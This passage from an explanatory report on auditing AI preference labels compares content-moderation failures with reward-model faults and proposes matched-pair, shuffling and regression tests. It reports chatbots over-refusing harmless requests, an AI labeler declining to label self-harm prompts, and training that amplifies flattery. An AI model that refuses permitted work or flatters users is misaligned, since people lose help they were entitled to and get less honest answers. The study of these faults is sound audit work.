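The experiment was exploratory and used one chatbot. The pairs also came from a set that the fixed-rule method had selected, so they may favour it. A simple phrase detector counted the refusals, and nobody checked whether the extra answers were any good. Both labelers were AI models, so the result is weak evidence about human raters.

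Recording the facts also lets an auditor see which step went wrong. Lyu and Rahmani compared the AI labeler's facts about 200 prompts with the majority view of six people. The labeler wrongly marked 43 prompts as requests for step-by-step instructions and never missed a real one. Every error was therefore of the kind that makes a refusal look justified on a sensitive topic. The labeler also declined to classify eight of the 22 self-harm prompts marked as harmful in the test, and instead responded with messages such as advice to seek help. A developer that dropped those prompts would lose over a third of its labels on a subject where good answers matter a great deal.

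Some refusals don't come from preference labels. *Where do LLM values come from*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that learning to imitate example answers made the chatbot Olmo-3-7B refuse more, and that later training on preferences made it refuse less. An auditor who tested only the finished chatbot might blame the preference labels for refusals that those labels had reduced.

Separate safety filters can also block an answer. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions it asked Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reports that the later Fable 5.1 seldom refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects in tests without its production safeguards, but expects the filters around it to block some legitimate cybersecurity work. Auditors should test a model with its filters off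 before searching the reward data for the cause of refusals.

### Dialect

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. Its speakers may leave out "is", as in "What my partner iPhone PIN?" *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites 2019 research which found that human annotators and automated detectors tended to label tweets in AAL as offensive more often than other tweets. People who don't speak AAL often hear it as rude, and annotators may lack the social context to interpret it.

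The researchers tested whether 17 reward models had a similar bias. They took 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench and used software to translate the prompts and both responses into AAL. A fair reward model should prefer the same response in either version. All 17 were less accurate on the AAL versions, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

In one example of the drop in accuracy, a user asked about an iPhone PIN. When the question was in standard English, one reward model ranked a refusal to reveal the number above a response that gave it as "1234". The model reversed that ranking when the same question was in AAL.

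Mire and colleagues then compared scores for matching texts in the two varieties. On pairs translated by software, all 17 models scored the standard version higher on average. On 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated, six models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the AAL version higher and two showed no significant difference.

This disagreement makes the bias hard to interpret. In an earlier check, AAL-speaking linguistics students rated one part of the software's translations only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have penalised unnatural sentences rather than the dialect. The human-written pairs have a different weakness, because they came mostly from social media and had no prompts, whereas a reward model normally scores answers to a request.

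The drop in accuracy is easier to call a fault than the preference for standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Many users who write in AAL may prefer replies in standard English, but they would not want worse judgement about a medical or safety question because of how they phrased it.

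An auditor can test for dialect bias with matched pairs. Suppose AAL speakers write 1,000 responses in both varieties, with the same meaning, and the reward model scores the standard version higher in 570. If dialect made no difference, the expected number would be 500, with a standard error of:

√(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 15.8

The result is 70 pairs above the expected number, or 70 ÷ 15.8 ≈ 4.4 standard errors from an even split. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 100,000 tests. The auditor should also report the size of the score differences, because a model could score standard English higher in 570 pairs by amounts too small to affect a chatbot.

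The reward model may also be penalizing unusual wording in general. To test this, the auditor can rewrite the standard responses in an unusual style that has nothing to do with race, such as old-fashioned legal English. If the standard version wins 560 of 1,000 pairs against that style and 570 against AAL, the difference is well within the margin of error. That would suggest the penalty isn't specific to AAL. AAL speakers would still get lower scores, but adding a sentence about racial bias to the labeling guideline probably wouldn't fix the problem.

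Raters should judge the same pairs as the reward model. If they split evenly but the model favours standard English, the labels aren't directly penalising African American Language (AAL), and the bias more likely comes from the model or from how few AAL examples it has seen. If raters also favour standard English, the auditor can give half of them a guideline saying that dialect is not an error and see whether the preference shrinks. Mire and colleagues found little AAL in the preference datasets behind these models and call this scarcity a plausible, partial explanation for the bias. They didn't retrain a model with more AAL, so the cause remains open.

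### Languages with fewer speakers in the workforce

Platforms have often served some languages worse than others. Meta left out Tamil when it described its exception for medicine requests in Sri Lanka, and its employees said its AI moderation performed worse in languages other than English.

The evidence about reward data is less direct. The multilingual ratings in *HelpSteer3-Preference* are near-ties, from which a reward model learns only small score gaps, so its preferences could be weaker in those languages. But the near-ties may be due to the contractor or easier questions rather than the language.

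The matched-pair test works here too. Bilingual raters take 1,000 English comparisons that have a clear winner and translate them into Tamil. Native speakers then confirm that the same response should still win, since a refusal that is polite in English may sound rude in Tamil, and a joke may stop being funny. If the reward model makes more mistakes in Tamil than in English, the developer can train another copy with additional Tamil labels. An improvement would suggest that the first copy had too few labels, while continued errors would point to an underlying model that is too weak in Tamil.

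### Speed, length and flattery

Phoenix moderators spent under 30 seconds on each post. At GlobalLogic, one rater's time per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. A hurried rater might choose the longer response because it looks thorough, the one with tidy headings because it is easier to skim, or the one that agrees with the user because it sounds pleasant.

Raters do respond to these features. Length and formatting often contributed to the disagreements that Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied, and flattery also influences raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarises a study of existing preference data in which responses that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. It also cites a mathematical analysis of how training can amplify such a preference, so that a chatbot flatters more than the raters' choices alone would suggest.

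None of this shows that time pressure is the cause. People with an hour may also like long, neat answers that agree with them. The moderation evidence has the same gap, because Phoenix had no comparable group of moderators who worked more slowly. Its accuracy score may have stayed below target because of haste, confusing instructions or both.

A developer could find out by assigning raters at random to 15 or 30 minutes per task. Some pairs should contain a short correct response and a longer, better-formatted one with a factual mistake that takes a few minutes to check. With 1,000 judgements in each group, the results might be:

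| Time per task | Choose the longer, incorrect response | Learned gap in favour of the correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20% | 1.39 |
| 15 minutes | 26% | 1.05 |

The difference of six percentage points is about 3.2 standard errors, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. The gap in scores shrinks by about a quarter. The developer could test for flattery the same way by having the incorrect response agree with the user.

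Existing time records can't replace this experiment. Raters probably work fastest on easy pairs, so simply comparing fast and slow labels could make rushing look harmless or even helpful.

### Distressing material

Newton heard from Phoenix moderators who had started to believe conspiracy theories after watching videos about them at work. One former employee said he no longer believed 9/11 was a terrorist attack. These accounts give a reason to ask whether the material raters see affects their later labels, though they don't show that the moderators made worse decisions.

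Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a framework for studying this. They define "rater state" as a person's emotions, attention and ability to regulate both while working. A *rater state shift* is a sustained change in that state caused by the work or by wider pressures. It becomes a *rater state confound* when it affects the recorded label. If raters on the same team shift in similar ways, the result is *correlated rater state bias*.

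Suppose a fraction f of labels comes from people in a shifted state, and the shift changes their chance of preferring response A by δ. The overall share preferring A becomes:

p = p₀ + fδ

Here p₀ is the share without any shift. If 20% of labels come from distressed raters who are 15 percentage points likelier to prefer A, an even split becomes 53–47. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's score is then 0.12 higher than B's. Training can magnify this small gap. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that, in an idealised model, the odds of the chatbot writing A instead of B rise by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ measures how strongly training discourages changes to the chatbot. With λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

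Adding raters doesn't remove a shift they all share, and it may add less independent information than their number suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgements within each group are modestly correlated (0.1), their average is only about as precise as that of 48 independent raters.

The framework predicts that strained raters will favour replies with immediate and unconditional emotional support. A chatbot that learned this would echo a distressed user's feelings at length before suggesting help. From that idea, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive five predictions:

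| Where to look | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|
| Raters' labels over time | The more distressing material people have seen, the more they prefer unconditional validation |
| One chatbot on different subjects | The supportive style is strongest on trauma and loneliness, and weakest on factual questions |
| Chatbots whose raters worked under different conditions | They differ most on distressing subjects |
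| Replies to distressed users | Affected chatbots spend more of the reply validating feelings and less of it suggesting help |
| Borderline safety requests, such as mentions of suicidal thoughts | Affected chatbots offer emotional support more often and refuse less |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet collected data to test any of these. Their planned pilot would take 200 prompts and sample five responses to each from three training stages of the same open model, Tülu 3 8B. It would check whether their measures of emotional style are reliable and can distinguish between subjects and between training stages. They say it wouldn't test whether distress changed anyone's labels. The AI model GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for one of those stages, so human distress couldn't directly explain a change there.

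The prediction about raters' labels over time is the most useful one, because the others have too many competing explanations. For example, a chatbot may sound warm to grieving users because the company wants it to. Testing the prediction about labels requires linking them to what each rater had recently seen, and only developers and their contractors have the records to do that. The predicted direction may also be wrong, since exhausted people might prefer brisk answers. An audit should therefore look for any change in labels after distressing work, not just the predicted one.

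Exposing raters to disturbing material just for an experiment would be hard to justify. A kinder experiment would take a team that already handles such material, assign a random half of the raters to ordinary work for a week, and then have the whole team label the same pairs. If the two halves chose differently, recent exposure would be the likely reason.

### The order of the work

Raters may also judge the hundredth pair of the day differently from the first. An auditor can detect this by shuffling the work so that some raters see a given pair early in their shift and others see it late. If raters choose the longer response 52% of the time early and 58% late, their judgments have drifted during the day, because the pairs are the same.

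Older data can still provide clues, even though it wasn't shuffled for this purpose. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest using timestamps to estimate how long labelers had been working and how many sensitive prompts they had just seen. The auditor must also account for changes in the prompts, the chatbot and the guideline. Otherwise, the effect of a guideline introduced at midday could be mistaken for afternoon fatigue.

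The order of the two responses also matters, particularly for AI labelers. Lyu and Rahmani cite a 2026 study in which two AI judges in commercial use gave nearly the same results when they repeated a task, yet their choices depended heavily on which response came first. Swapping the responses reveals this bias, which repeating the question would miss. If a judge picks the first response both before and after the swap, its choice reflects position rather than quality.

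Shuffling the responses stops position from systematically favoring one kind of answer, but it doesn't make the choices any better. If an AI labeler picks whichever response comes first in 20% of pairs, shuffling makes those labels random. It is better to show the labeler each pair in both orders and send the pairs with conflicting answers to a person.

### Value choices inside a label

Facebook's rule on white nationalism contained a political judgement, but a moderator could apply it by checking a few words. Such judgements can be even harder to see in preference labels, which record which response was preferred but not why.

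UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset, contains about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. GPT-4, rather than human raters, scored every response for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well it followed instructions. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that a later version reduced these scores to one label per prompt, with the highest-scoring response as the winner and a random choice from the other three as the loser.

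*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 analysis, tests what those labels reward. It took 500 random pairs and had three independent scorers judge them again:

| Scorer | Agreement with UltraFeedback's labels |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a general reward model | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM-8B, a general reward model | 74.6% |
| The part of ArmoRM-8B that scores safety | 45.2% |

The analysis concludes that the labels contain a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety, and are not a neutral measure of quality. The large gap between the general and safety scorers supports this. But the safety scorer's 45.2% is only slightly below the 50% that coin flips would produce, so the labels are mostly unrelated to safety, as this scorer measures it, rather than opposed to it. Safety may not matter for many pairs. If both responses are pancake recipes, for example, a safety scorer will rank one higher for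 some trivial reason. Repeating the test on pairs where one response is clearly dangerous would show much more about how the labels weigh helpfulness against safety when the two conflict.

The most likely cause is the scoring scheme, because none of its four criteria is safety. Nobody relabeled the pairs with safety as a fifth criterion, so this is an inference. HH-RLHF provides stronger evidence that instructions matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that, on jailbreak prompts, a reward model trained on the dataset's helpfulness labels preferred harmful answers far more often than one trained on its harmlessness labels. The prompts in the two halves also differed, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the instructions.

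### Which features earn a high score

SEAL, short for Systematic Error Analysis for Value Alignment, is a method for finding out what a reward model has learned to reward. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, applied it to a reward model that had trained on the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. It has three steps:

1. A language model tags each text with features. Two were intended targets, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were "spoiler" features that the reward model might pick up by accident, such as eloquence and a positive tone.
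2. The reward model scores every text.
3. A regression estimates how many points each feature adds when the other features stay the same.

The regression has the form:

score = prompt baseline + β₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × feature₂ + … + error

Each feature is 1 if the text has it and 0 otherwise, so β is the number of points the feature adds. Harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence 0.81. If two texts differed only in harmlessness, the Bradley-Terry formula would give the harmless one an 89% chance of winning. For eloquence alone, the chance would be 69%.

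Before training on HH-RLHF, an earlier version of the same reward model scored texts 0.85 points lower for harmlessness and 1.40 points higher for eloquence. Training on the labels therefore made the model reward harmlessness and reduced, but didn't eliminate, the bonus for eloquence.

After training, the reward model still gave the higher score to the response raters had rejected in 26% of pairs. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier version's scores had matched the raters' choices but the new version's did not. Revel and colleagues also found that rewriting responses in a more positive tone often made the disagreements worse.

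Not all of the 26% are clearly the reward model's mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo, which tagged the features, agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked their way both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model ranked the other way both times. The raters may have labeled some pairs in the second group carelessly, or the two AI models may apply a similar standard of helpfulness and harmlessness that differs from the raters'. People would have to read a sample of the pairs to tell.

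SEAL finds associations rather than causes, and it depends on accurate tags. If GPT-4 Turbo tends to tag eloquent answers as harmless, the regression may attribute some of eloquence's effect on the score to harmlessness. An auditor can follow up by editing one feature at a time and rescoring the text.

An auditor could still use the method to search for many of moderation's failures at once with little effort, by adding tags for refusals, AAL, length, agreement with the user and quoted slurs. If refusals earn extra points on harmless prompts, the reward model will encourage over-refusal. Running the regression separately on labels from each guideline version, contractor or time limit would show where to investigate next.

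### How well each parallel holds up

In the table below, "shown" means tests have found the failure in reward data or in models trained on it. "Plausible" means the evidence is mixed or indirect, and "untested" means the proposed link still needs a direct test.

| Moderation failure | Parallel in preference labeling | Grade | What is known about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing harmless posts | Labels that teach a chatbot to refuse harmless requests | Shown | The reward data caused it in three older models. The guideline and the poor choice of responses may both have contributed |
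| Treating mentions of a group as attacks on it | More refusals of safe prompts about some groups | Shown | An uneven mix of training examples explains part of it in two of three models |
| Flagging AAL as offensive | Reward models that judge AAL less accurately | Plausible | Lack of AAL in the data may contribute, and so may unnatural translations |
| Weak moderation in less-served languages | Weaker or less accurate preferences in those languages | Plausible | Nobody has separated the effects of language, raters and question difficulty in the HelpSteer3 data |
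| Rushed decisions | Time pressure that makes raters favour length, formatting or flattery | Untested | Raters do favour these features, but the role of time pressure is unknown |
| Harm from distressing material | Exposure that changes which responses raters prefer | Untested | The rater-state framework offers predictions but no results |
| Tired or inconsistent judgement during a shift | Labels that depend on when a rater sees a pair | Untested | Shuffled work would separate fatigue from changes in the pairs |
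| Political choices inside neutral-looking rules | Labels that favour one value over another without saying so | Shown | The instructions or scoring criteria are the likeliest cause, but no test has fully isolated them |
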